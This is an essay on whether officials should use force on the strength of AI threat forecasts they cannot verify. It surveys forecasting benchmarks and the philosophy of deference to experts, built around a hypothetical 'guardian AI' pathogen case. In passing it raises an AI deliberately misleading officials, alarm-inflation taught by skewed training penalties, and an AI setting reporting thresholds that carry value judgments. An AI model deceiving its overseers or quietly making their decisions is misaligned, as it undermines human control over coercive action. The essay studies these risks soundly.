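# Deference to AI threat forecasts that people cannot verify

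## The question, the terms, and how well AI systems forecast now

Deference to AI threat forecasts is the problem in AI governance of whether people should authorize force because an AI system predicts a harm, when they cannot confirm the prediction. Philosophers have long asked when a layperson should take an expert's word, and governments have long acted on intelligence that they could not show to the public. AI adds the possibility of a forecaster better than every person who might check it. Nobody has shown that such a forecaster exists, but AI systems that predict elections, wars and prices have improved quickly since 2025, and start-ups now sell their forecasts to hedge funds and large companies. One of these firms, Mantic, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

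Suppose a government runs a guardian AI, a hypothetical and very capable system whose task is limited to preventing catastrophes. It reports a 30% chance that a group in a named building will release an engineered pathogen within 60 days, and it recommends raiding the building and quarantining the streets around it. The government's own analysts can neither reproduce the estimate nor show that it is wrong, and someone has to decide what to do.

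The 30% figure is a threat forecast, meaning a stated probability that a specified harm will occur by a specified date unless someone intervenes. The raid and the quarantine are coercive action, meaning the use or threat of force against people who have not consented. A seizure, a forced shutdown or a military strike would also count. The officials are deferring if they adopt the 30% as their own estimate because it came from the AI, without assessing the reasons for it. The forecast is uncheckable for them because, before they must act, they can assess whether it is correct only by trusting the forecaster. Whether a forecast is uncheckable depends on who is deciding and how long they have. A national laboratory with until Friday might be able to check a forecast that a mayor cannot check by tonight.

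### Why a forecast may be uncheckable

People tend to use "we can't verify it" for several different troubles, and the remedies differ.

The most obvious reason the officials cannot verify the forecast is that its date has not come. On day 61 everyone will know whether the group released anything, but waiting until then amounts to refusing the raid and leaves the danger in place. Acting early does not settle the question sooner, because the forecast was about what would happen *unless someone intervened*, and nobody can observe that once the police have emptied the building.

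People may also be unable to see the evidence behind a forecast. The estimate might rest on intercepted messages that another agency guards, or on commercial records that a supplier will not release. Granting access solves this problem, and can take only an afternoon if the right person authorizes it.

The AI's reasoning can also be too long or too hard to follow. The AI might hand over everything it used, say forty thousand purchase records and a statistical argument that links a few dozen of them, and the analysts might still be unable to tell whether the argument holds. More access wouldn't help because they already have the files. More skill and more time would help somewhat, since a larger team with better tools could check some of the reasoning within the 60 days. How much they could check depends on how much more capable the AI is than they are, and if the AI is capable enough, it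 might not be much.

Finally, the claim is a probability, so one outcome cannot refute it. Skilled analysts with full access could judge whether 30% is a fair reading of the evidence, but even they could not tell whether the right number was 30%, 10% or 60% just by seeing whether the group releases the pathogen. A large number of other forecasts from the same source would help, because somebody could then count how often its 30% forecasts came true.

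The pathogen forecast probably has all of these problems. If officials can't solve any of them within 60 days, they can judge the forecast only by the forecaster's record, and they must decide how to score that record.

### Scoring a forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 20% of the events it gives a 20% probability occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The Brier score depends on both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

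Here are three invented forecasters on the same ten questions, two of which turned out "yes".

| Forecaster | The 2 events that happened | The 8 that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% each | 20% each | 0.16 |
| B | 50% each | 50% for two, 0% for six | 0.10 |
| C | 60% each | 40% each | 0.16 |

Forecaster A gave every event a 20% chance and two of the ten happened, so A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. If the ten questions were about plots against ten buildings, A would know how many plots there were but not which buildings the police should protect. C discriminates perfectly, because every event that happened got a higher number than every event that didn't. But C is badly calibrated, since the "40%" events never happened and the "60%" events always did. A and C have the same Brier score. B is calibrated, separates the cases fairly well, and has the best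 Brier score of the three.

By the same arithmetic, a forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. If the pathogen were released, the guardian AI would score worse on that question than someone who had forecast 50%, but one result is almost no evidence of its skill.

One result can change forecasters' scores substantially, even across a respectable number of questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts made by people, compared its forecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races in November 2026. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the forecasters 0.086 and the market 0.101, where lower is better. Those scores assume that Mary Peltola would win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. If her opponent won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130, so this one race would change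 each score by more than the original gap of 0.015 between them.

Good Judgment's forecasters are superforecasters, people with a long record of forecasting more accurately than almost everyone else in the same tournaments. AI forecasts are usually compared with theirs. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

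### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

An AI forecaster today is usually a general-purpose large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes trying one made by the company FutureSearch. He asked it how likely respiratory infections in the United States were to halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it answered 7% and gave its reasons.

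Alexander claimed that AI systems of this kind had caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) replies that they likely have on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark and the only one that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset questions" from templates and published data series, such as economic statistics or counts of armed conflict. "Market questions" come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events.

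The word "likely" is based on a statistical test. The institute assumed that a given AI system and the superforecasters are equally accurate, then calculated how often chance would produce a gap as large as the one it saw. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually reject equality only below 0.05, so the institute could not reject it for any of the four. This does not show that they are equal, since a small or noisy sample can also give high p-values. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead. On market questions alone, though, Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

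In this comparison, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024, while the AI systems have been answering newer ones. The institute therefore adjusts scores for question difficulty. For a market question, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price, so a forecaster's adjusted score is its Brier score minus the market's. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have since resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. Cassi beat the market by 0.0220, on different questions in another year. These figures come from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis that recomputed the benchmark's scores from its public data.

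The institute announced a fresh round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results from it had appeared by early December.

AI systems have quickly narrowed the gap with the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench still trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081, though models had by then passed the median member of the public. A month later *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system of that name, claimed results statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Some sceptics have also changed their views. One is the forecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future (2026). In 2025 he held that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in August 2026 he wrote that they were now close. He works with Preseen,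 a company that builds such systems, and he still considers the tournament successes more like exhibition results than strict contests.

### Head to head on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has had people and AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time, which ForecastBench has not done since 2024. The Metaculus results come from two competitions with rather different groups of human forecasters.

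The better known is the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. An AI won it for the first time in the season that ended on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as what Brent crude would cost, or whether a hantavirus outbreak on the ship MV Hondius would reach at least five people who had not been passengers. The Hindustan Times reported that Jeffrey Liang, a man in Texas, built the winning system alone in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups with more than $15 million between them. The newspaper also noted that the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the cup looks only about four months ahead. Another limit may be that the cup rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which presumably suits a program that can revise its answers at any hour. The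 next cup runs until 1 January 2027.

The stricter test is FutureEval, where Metaculus picks ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", for their record on the platform. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots took part. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros never saw and merged their answers into a team forecast. It then compared this forecast with the Pros' team forecast on 99 shared questions. It hid the Pros' answers so the bots couldn't copy them. The Pros had three days for each question and could talk to one another, while the bots had the last hour and a half.

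For a question that resolves "yes", the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the Pros' probability. A score of zero is a draw, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The right-hand column below gives a rough equivalent of each season's average that is easier to interpret.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Bots' probability for the true answer where the Pros gave 50% |
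|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The spring lead was too small to distinguish from luck. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' score. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. The summer gap was smaller still. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935, which is almost no evidence of a difference.

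The humans look better in the individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros held six of the top ten places. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best bots. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) published projections in which AI systems could pass the Pros by mid-2027, and nothing since then makes that look too early.

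### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment has been the most vocal critic of the parity claim. Its commercial interest in the answer is a reason to examine its arguments closely rather than ignore them.

Good Judgment's chief complaint is that nobody has directly compared the newer models with superforecasters. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* (2026), Warren Hatch, who speaks for the company, quotes the Forecasting Research Institute's confirmation that the two groups have no questions in common. He wants a comparison with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules, and says that the AI laboratories have not taken up his invitation. He does not think FutureEval settles the matter, because Metaculus Pros are not superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that the superforecasters in the 2024 baseline worked largely alone and hardly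 updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. The company points to experimental evidence that teams beat individuals.

The comparison is also unfair to AI systems in some ways. A reader of an earlier post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, pointed out that the benchmark compares one AI forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. This matters less now that the best AI entries pool several models. On the other hand, the institute keeps testing new AI entries, so one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that a participant in the institute's survey of experts made this point.

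FutureEval seems the best available answer to the complaint about shared questions. Its human forecasters may not be Good Judgment's, but they are strong, they conferred, and they forecast the same events as the bots in the same weeks. They finished almost level with the bots. When Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* in July, it could still cite the Pros' lead over the machines "by a large margin". It could no longer do so after Metaculus posted the spring report on 2 September.

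The objection that AI systems copy market prices is harder to dismiss. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question. Good Judgment cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. It also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but, by its own account, relied on market trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters had beaten the market on such decisions.

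Dominus compared 527 entries that had enough resolved questions with the price ForecastBench had given them, and 442 scored significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also had the prices, came close. Their uncorrected p-values were 0.004 and 0.017, which deserve some weight because other people had singled out both before the analysis. The institute also runs its own baseline models with and without the price. On a scale where answering 50% to everything earns 50 points, they score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have earned about 70.9.

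The baseline models are simpler than Cassi's system, and no one has published the same paired test for the leading entries. Trading profits are also some evidence that the best systems use information that market prices don't reflect, because a program that only copied those prices could not make money from them. FutureSearch reports a gain of 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. But we hear about the traders who won, and beating other Kalshi traders does not show that a system can beat the best forecasters.

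The copying question matters in practice for the officials with the pathogen forecast. Nobody trades contracts on whether a particular group will release a pathogen from a particular building, so a forecaster whose skill consists mostly of improving on public prices would have none to work from.

### Questions on which nobody knows

Most questions in public tournaments are about whether something will happen. A threat forecast estimates the chance that something will happen *unless someone intervenes*, and officials also need to know the chance that it will happen even if they do. Forecasters have much less of a record on these conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year ago and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to a November 2026 Astral Codex Ten article written after conversations with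 the institute's staff. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A new measurement is under way.

A conditional forecast can reflect correlation rather than causation. Police raid the buildings that worry them, so past records may well show that raids go together with later violence. A system that had learned only this pattern would give a higher probability of attack "if there is a raid" than "if there is no raid", which would be correct about the records but useless as advice on whether to raid. Causal forecasts are also hard to score, because researchers can't observe what happens both with and without the same raid. The institute gets around this by having AI systems forecast games of Freeciv, a free strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

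The best real-world evidence on causal forecasting so far comes from economics, and it is encouraging. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and asked them to forecast the size of each effect before they could have seen the results. The newest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, against 0.082 for a rule that predicted the average effect found in the other papers. The models also tended to give wider uncertainty ranges for effects that were harder to predict. Vivalt did not put the same questions to human forecasters, so we can't tell from this study whether models or people forecast better. Longer study plans went with more accurate forecasts, but groups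 planning attacks try not to leave a document like a trial plan, which sets out exactly what will be done, to whom and when.

Some threat forecasts, such as a forecast that a state will start a war within ten years, also look further ahead than those that tournaments test. The pathogen case does not have this problem, because 60 days is well within the tested range. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

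Astral Codex Ten notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. These errors may amount to one large miss, because all AI capabilities move together, in which case the forecasting method is better than its record suggests. Or the usual method, which starts from how often things happened in the past and adjusts a little, may fail where the past is a poor guide. If the second explanation is right, it should worry anyone who relies on forecasts about engineered pathogens, where technology also moves fast and there is little history to draw on. A separate and worse difficulty is how little any track record can prove about forecasts of very rare events.

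### How much room there is above the best people

All this concerns current AI systems. A guardian AI would be a later, better system, and the argument for obeying it usually assumes that it would forecast far better than any human. People disagree about whether events are predictable enough to make that possible.

Daniel Reeves argues that there may not be much room to improve on the best human forecasters. A 2010 study he co-authored found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports and 6% on film takings. Perhaps the simple models were already near the limit of what can be predicted, and the rest is irreducible chance. If so, AI forecasters will level off at or slightly above the best human standard.

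Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will forecast far better than top humans. Alexander argues that sport is a bad guide to how much room for improvement remains, because leagues keep it unpredictable with salary caps and draft systems that even out the teams. In the sports data, markets beat a constant guess of 50% by only 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, where many questions are geopolitical, the Pros beat that guess by 0.13 points, so they have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports result seems to allow. He then extrapolates roughly on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improved on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would score about 56. If it improved by as much as the team Samotsvety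 claims to have improved on ordinary superforecasters, it would score about 65. He treats these as rough estimates, and they assume the size of the jump they are meant to estimate, but they do show that a large improvement would not require anything extraordinary.

The pathogen case contains both kinds of uncertainty. The group either has a dangerous culture in its freezer today or does not, and a better forecaster with better evidence could become nearly certain which is true. But whether the group will release the pathogen may depend on a quarrel that its members have not had yet. Weather forecasts become no better than chance at about 15 days, however good the computer, and forecasts of human plans may have a limit of their own. So the officials cannot tell from a figure of 30% alone whether the AI's forecast could be improved or is already as good as any forecast could be.

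AI forecasting systems can already fairly be called superhuman in speed and price. A team of superforecasters can take a week and charge more than $10,000 to answer one question, according to the Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch's system takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. AI systems are also more accurate than ordinary members of the public. The evidence suggests that they match the best human forecasters on short-range questions about public events, but no study that gave both the same questions has yet shown an AI outperforming a team of top forecasters. The idea that the guardian AI would be better than people at forecasting secret plots is therefore supposition, though not a foolish one given how well bots performed by the middle of 2025. Officials who received the 30% figure today would have no measured reason to trust it more than the same figure from a very good human forecaster,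 and nobody has measured how good that forecaster would be at finding pathogen plots.

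## Deferring to experts: believing them and obeying them

The officials with the pathogen forecast are in a fairly ordinary position, because most of what anybody believes about medicine, engines or physics comes from people whose work they could not check. Whether to believe such people and whether to obey them are separate questions. Officials considering a raid face both, since they must decide how likely the attack is and then whether to send in the police.

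### Believing for reasons you do not have

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that laypeople can rationally believe claims for which they have no evidence. As a layperson himself, he believed that relativity physics is correct, but he had struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus and doubted that he could ever follow the evidence.

Suppose a physicist has evidence for a claim. Her neighbour has none, but he has good reason to think she has done the work needed to get it, perhaps because other physicists recommend her. Hardwig concludes that the neighbour has good reason to believe the claim too, even if he could not understand her evidence. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would count as irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder beliefs.

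Hardwig also thinks that once the neighbour accepts the physicist as the expert, he cannot rationally reject her view. He can raise objections, but only someone with her training can tell whether they are any good. He can still question whether she has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is protecting a colleague. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other physicists, who can test her arguments directly.

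The chain of trust has to end with someone who holds the evidence. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not have explained how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. He suggests that perhaps the group knew the result even though no single author did. A guardian AI's forecast doesn't fit this account very well. Engineers built the system and evaluators tested it, but perhaps no one understands the argument that leads from forty thousand purchase records to a figure of 30%. If the evidence only has to exist somewhere, the chain can end with the AI. But people trust a physicist partly because other physicists could redo her work and catch her mistakes, and nobody could do that for the AI.

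### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Hardwig describes a layperson's trust as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks it need not be, because a layperson who can't judge a claim may still have evidence about the person making it. He lists five kinds: the arguments that rival experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to assess experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He had human rivals in mind, and some of these kinds of evidence are worth much less with a guardian AI that no person can match.

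Goldman doubts that an expert's arguments can directly help a layperson much, since only experts can assess most of the premises. The arguments can help indirectly, because if one expert rebuts every point and her rival never manages a reply, an onlooker can infer that she probably knows more. But the guardian AI would out-argue the government's analysts if its forecast were right, and quite possibly if it were wrong, so winning the argument would be weak evidence for the forecast. Goldman also warns that polished presentation misleads people. Google DeepMind's Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that language models can sound logical and authoritative even when they are making things up.

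Agreement from other experts seems more promising, and Goldman works out mathematically when it counts. Let H be the hypothesis that the group is planning a release, X the guardian AI and Y a second AI. If both believe H, their combined evidence multiplies the odds of H by

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)].

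The second bracket measures what Y adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, that bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone.

Suppose, using invented figures, that officials initially think there is a 2% chance of a plot, and that the guardian AI raises the alarm for 90% of real plots and 5% of innocent groups.

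| Second AI that also raises the alarm | Its agreement multiplies the odds by | Probability of a plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27% |
| A copy of the first | 1 | 27% |
| One that backs 95% of the first AI's correct alarms and 80% of its false ones | 1.19 | 30% |
| One just as accurate, with independent errors | 18 | 87% |

Agreement between AI systems trained on much the same text and reading the same intelligence feed could easily be worth little more than agreement between copies of one system. Marchal and colleagues worry about such similarity, and also about AI agents producing content that appears to come from several independent sources. Human analysts' endorsement of the forecast also adds little if they have already read the AI's report. Agreement would be valuable if different people built the second system, gave it different data and kept the first system's answer from it.

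Appraisals and credentials have a similar weakness. A medical degree is useful because people who have mastered medicine award it, but nobody has mastered what the guardian AI does. Evaluators could still certify that they scored its past forecasts fairly and that it had not seen the answers, which would make its track record more trustworthy. Marchal and colleagues propose that once AI outperforms human knowledge, evaluators should focus less on whether its answers are accurate and more on whether its reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. Inconsistent reasoning would be a good reason to doubt the pathogen forecast, but a consistent argument could still be wrong, and a correct one might seem implausible because it relies on something people don't know.

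Officials can make better use of evidence of bias, because they need no expertise in pathogens to look for it. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports funded by drug companies. Officials can ask who sells the AI and whether alarms increase the budget of the agency that runs it. They can also ask how its developers scored it in training, because penalizing missed attacks much more than false alarms may have taught it to exaggerate. They would find it harder to rule out that the AI is misleading them on purpose.

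Goldman thinks track records are probably the best evidence a layperson can get. They can be checked even when no human matches the forecaster's expertise. Hardly anyone alive in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. People can therefore check whether an astronomer is repeatedly right about eclipses without learning astronomy themselves. Goldman adds that many expert achievements, such as landing a spacecraft on the moon, are very unlikely to be luck because there are so many ways to get them wrong. Yes-or-no forecasts are easier to get right by guessing, so a few correct ones are much weaker evidence of expertise.

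### Replacing your judgement or adding to it

Suppose the AI's record is excellent. Should the officials then give any weight to their own view of the group? The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's answer, in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, is that they should not. She defends preemption, the view that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons and not be weighed with them. She adapted it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who had developed it for commands. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, restates the main argument for AI systems, though he ends up rejecting the conclusion. It goes like this:

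1. On questions of this kind, the authority is right more often than you are.
2. If you mix your own judgement with the authority's, you will be right less often than if you had simply adopted its answer.
3. You want to be right as often as possible.
4. So you should replace your reasons with the authority's judgement.

Ranking two judges, as the opening premise requires, may not always make sense. The blog post *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) points out that one person may have better evidence while another reasons better about the subject, so neither is simply superior. The guardian AI may be much better than a police officer at analysing purchase records but have less information about the street.

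The premise about mixing is true only in some cases. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, an official does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right 79% of the time, so if the official needs only a yes or a no, she should always go with the AI. But a decision about a raid depends on a probability, and her opinion changes that probability, because the AI is right 95% of the time when the two agree. Three policies would score as follows over many questions, with lower Brier scores better as before.

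| What the official does | Probability she gives the AI's answer when they agree | When they disagree | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the AI's 90% every time | 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| Weighs both opinions by their records | 95% | 79% | 0.084 |
| Averages the AI's probability with her own | 80% | 60% | 0.113 |

Weighing the opinions correctly is slightly more accurate than deferring, and simple averaging is much less accurate than either. Whether combining opinions lowers accuracy therefore depends on how well people weigh them. The example also favors the official, because if the AI had already used everything she knows, it would make many of the same mistakes as she does and her opinion would add less.

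The preemptionist has more trouble when the official knows something that the AI does not. Suppose the 30% forecast rests mostly on deliveries of growth medium and a fermenter to the building over the past month. The official, who lives nearby, knows that a small yeast supplier has been renting the basement during that time, under a verbal agreement that no database records. If this fact is ten times as likely when no release is coming as when one is, it should lower the probability from 30% to about 4%. If she replaces all her own reasons with the AI's judgement, she stays at 30% and may send armed police to raid the supplier.

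The official can tell the AI about the tenant, as Lange recommends, and if the forecast falls to 4% the problem is solved. But some knowledge is hard to put into words, and there may be no time. The forecast may also stay at 30%, and then she can't tell whether the AI already knew about the tenant or has misjudged how much the fact matters. Lange warns that a strong record encourages people to assume that an AI has already considered whatever they know.

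A preemptionist can also say that the missing tenant gives her a reason to doubt the AI. On this version of the view, she gives up her own reasons about the group but keeps any reasons to think the AI unreliable on this question, so she may stop deferring about this building. I think this handles the case, but a preemptionist who says it concedes much of what the critics of preemption wanted, since a single fact about the building can then override the authority.

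The preemptionist can still worry about abuse. Officials who may overrule the AI whenever they know something special will often think they do when they don't. Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), dealt with a similar worry about commands by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. If exactly one number in a long column has a fraction, a whole-number total is clearly wrong, and you can see that without adding anything up. But a total might be off by thousands and look fine. The missing tenant is a clear mistake in this sense, because the official can spot it without redoing the AI's analysis. She could not spot a subtle error in that analysis that turned 1% into 30%.

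Lackey's *To preempt or not to preempt* rejects both always adding an authority's reasons to one's own and always replacing one's own reasons with the authority's. That seems right, but officials need more definite guidance.

### When to stop deferring

Lange defends a total evidence view, on which an authority's judgement is strong evidence to weigh with the rest. In practice he tells people to defer to a recognized AI authority unless one of four conditions holds:

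- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The tenant in the basement satisfies the last of these. The condition about disagreement would be nearly useless if the guardian AI had no equal, unless the government had commissioned a second one. People can look for recurring errors, and the AI forecasters of 2026 already show a possible one, since they underestimated AI progress every year.

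But nobody has validated an AI on secret plots, so officials who received the pathogen forecast today and followed Lange's condition about domains would withhold deference before looking at the evidence. He accepts that few current systems easily qualify as authorities. The ones that come close, such as some medical imaging systems, have been clinically validated in a narrow domain, and doctors can question an odd result.

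Officials who don't defer to the AI still need a probability. If they put the chance of a release at one in ten thousand before the AI raised the alarm, it would be foolish to keep that estimate merely because nobody has validated the AI on plots. They should presumably move some way towards 30%, but Lange's conditions don't indicate how far. This matters because 3% might justify watching the building, while 30% would justify entering it.

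The preemptionist might also say that Lange has conceded most of the argument. He has the user defer unless one of four conditions applies, and three of those concern the AI's reliability, which sophisticated preemptionists also allow people to question. The two sides would therefore give officials the same advice most of the time. They differ more about what officials should do while they defer. Lange wants people to keep exercising their own judgement, because specialists who always defer may lose the skill to notice when the AI is wrong. He also fears that they will miss the signs of trouble, since AI systems do not hesitate or show self-doubt as human experts do. This second worry seems too strong for forecasting systems that state probabilities and give reasons, but his point about lost skill is hard to dismiss. If the AI is right for ten years, the analysts who are supposed to catch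 its first serious mistake will be out of practice.

### Whether a machine can be an authority

Some philosophers think this discussion starts from a mistake, because a machine can't be an authority. The opposing view comes mainly from Rico Hauswald, whose article *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* appeared in 2025. As Lange presents Hauswald's functional approach, a source is an authority if it is in a better position than you to provide reliable knowledge. It doesn't need to have beliefs or intend to tell you anything, so a sufficiently accurate forecaster qualifies even if it is a machine.

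In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) replies to Hauswald that language models cannot be epistemic authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. Sparrow et al. (2025) similarly argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's output can justify belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that high predictive accuracy does not give an AI genuine expertise or oblige people to rely on it.

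The demand for responsibility seems too strong when applied to belief. Nobody can hold a thermometer responsible, but its reading can give me an excellent reason to think I have a fever. Sparrow and his co-authors could reply that the manufacturer is responsible for it, which is true, but I would have the same reason if the manufacturer had gone bankrupt, provided the thermometer had been accurate so far. The demand is much more reasonable when applied to action. If the police break down the wrong door, the people inside are entitled to an answer from someone who can be questioned, dismissed or sued. An AI's track record can give officials grounds to believe its forecasts, but the officials are still the ones who have to answer for acting on them.

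### Being right and being in charge

Raz developed preemption to explain commands, and his account seems to imply that a good enough adviser could become a ruler. His normal justification thesis is that the usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by relying on your own judgment. Climbers, for example, already want to get home alive. If they are more likely to do so by turning back when their guide tells them to than by judging the snow themselves, the guide has authority over them on whether to turn back.

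The guardian AI could play the guide's role. The officials already have reason to prevent an epidemic and to avoid raiding innocent people. If they would do both more reliably by following the AI's recommendations than by deciding for themselves, the AI seems to have authority over them under Raz's thesis.

Authority over the officials would not automatically extend to the people being raided. Raz's test applies to each person separately and depends on that person's own reasons. Residents of the quarantined streets have reason not to spread a disease, so the test may be met in their case. An innocent member of the group has no plot to abandon, and it is much less clear which of her own reasons she would serve better by submitting to the raid.

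David Estlund objects in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that it is a fallacy to infer from someone's expertise that they are entitled to give orders. My doctor knows better than I do what I should eat, and I would be healthier if I obeyed her, but that doesn't give her the right to control my diet. Estlund argues that such a right requires a justification that the people under command could reasonably accept.

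Raz later added that authority is legitimate only on matters where getting the right result is more important than deciding for yourself, which partly answers Estlund's objection. What to eat is plausibly each person's own decision, but whether to release a pathogen is not, so a plotter can't complain that the state took that choice from him. Estlund's objection is stronger for everyone else in the case, because a city's residents have a claim to help decide how many wrongful raids to accept to prevent one attack, however well an AI forecasts.

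Commands also differ from beliefs, so applying an argument about one to the other is risky. A government's order to drive on the left gives people a new reason to do so, but a doctor's belief that I have pneumonia doesn't change whether I have it. Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) accepts that an expert's word preempts our own reasons but denies that an analogue of Raz's thesis explains why. Wright's *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) also argues that Raz's arguments do not extend to belief. Arguments for believing an expert may also fail to show that we should obey one. Part of the reason to obey a quarantine order is that it works only if nearly everybody follows the same one. A government can coordinate people this way because they already look to it for orders, and an AI doesn't gain that ability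 by forecasting well.

### How a probability becomes an order

Officials might trust the guardian AI to estimate the probability that the group will release the pathogen. They might also trust it to weigh the harms, including how bad a wrongful raid is compared with a missed attack, and to choose a response, such as raiding the building, searching it or continuing to watch. Two officials can both accept the 30% estimate and still disagree about the raid because one of them minds wrongful raids more.

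A forecasting record is good evidence about the probability, but at best indirect evidence about the choice of response and the valuation. Choosing a response depends partly on conditional forecasts, which AI systems have been worse at making. The valuation is not a forecast, so nothing that happens by day 61 could show that a city was right to accept one wrongful raid to avoid a 30% risk.

In theory, then, officials could take the number from the AI and decide the rest themselves, but I doubt this separation would last long. The guardian AI presumably watches thousands of groups and reports only a few, so it needs a threshold for what to report. Any threshold reflects a judgment about how bad false alarms are compared with missed attacks. Unless people set the threshold, the AI makes part of that value judgment before any official reads the forecast.

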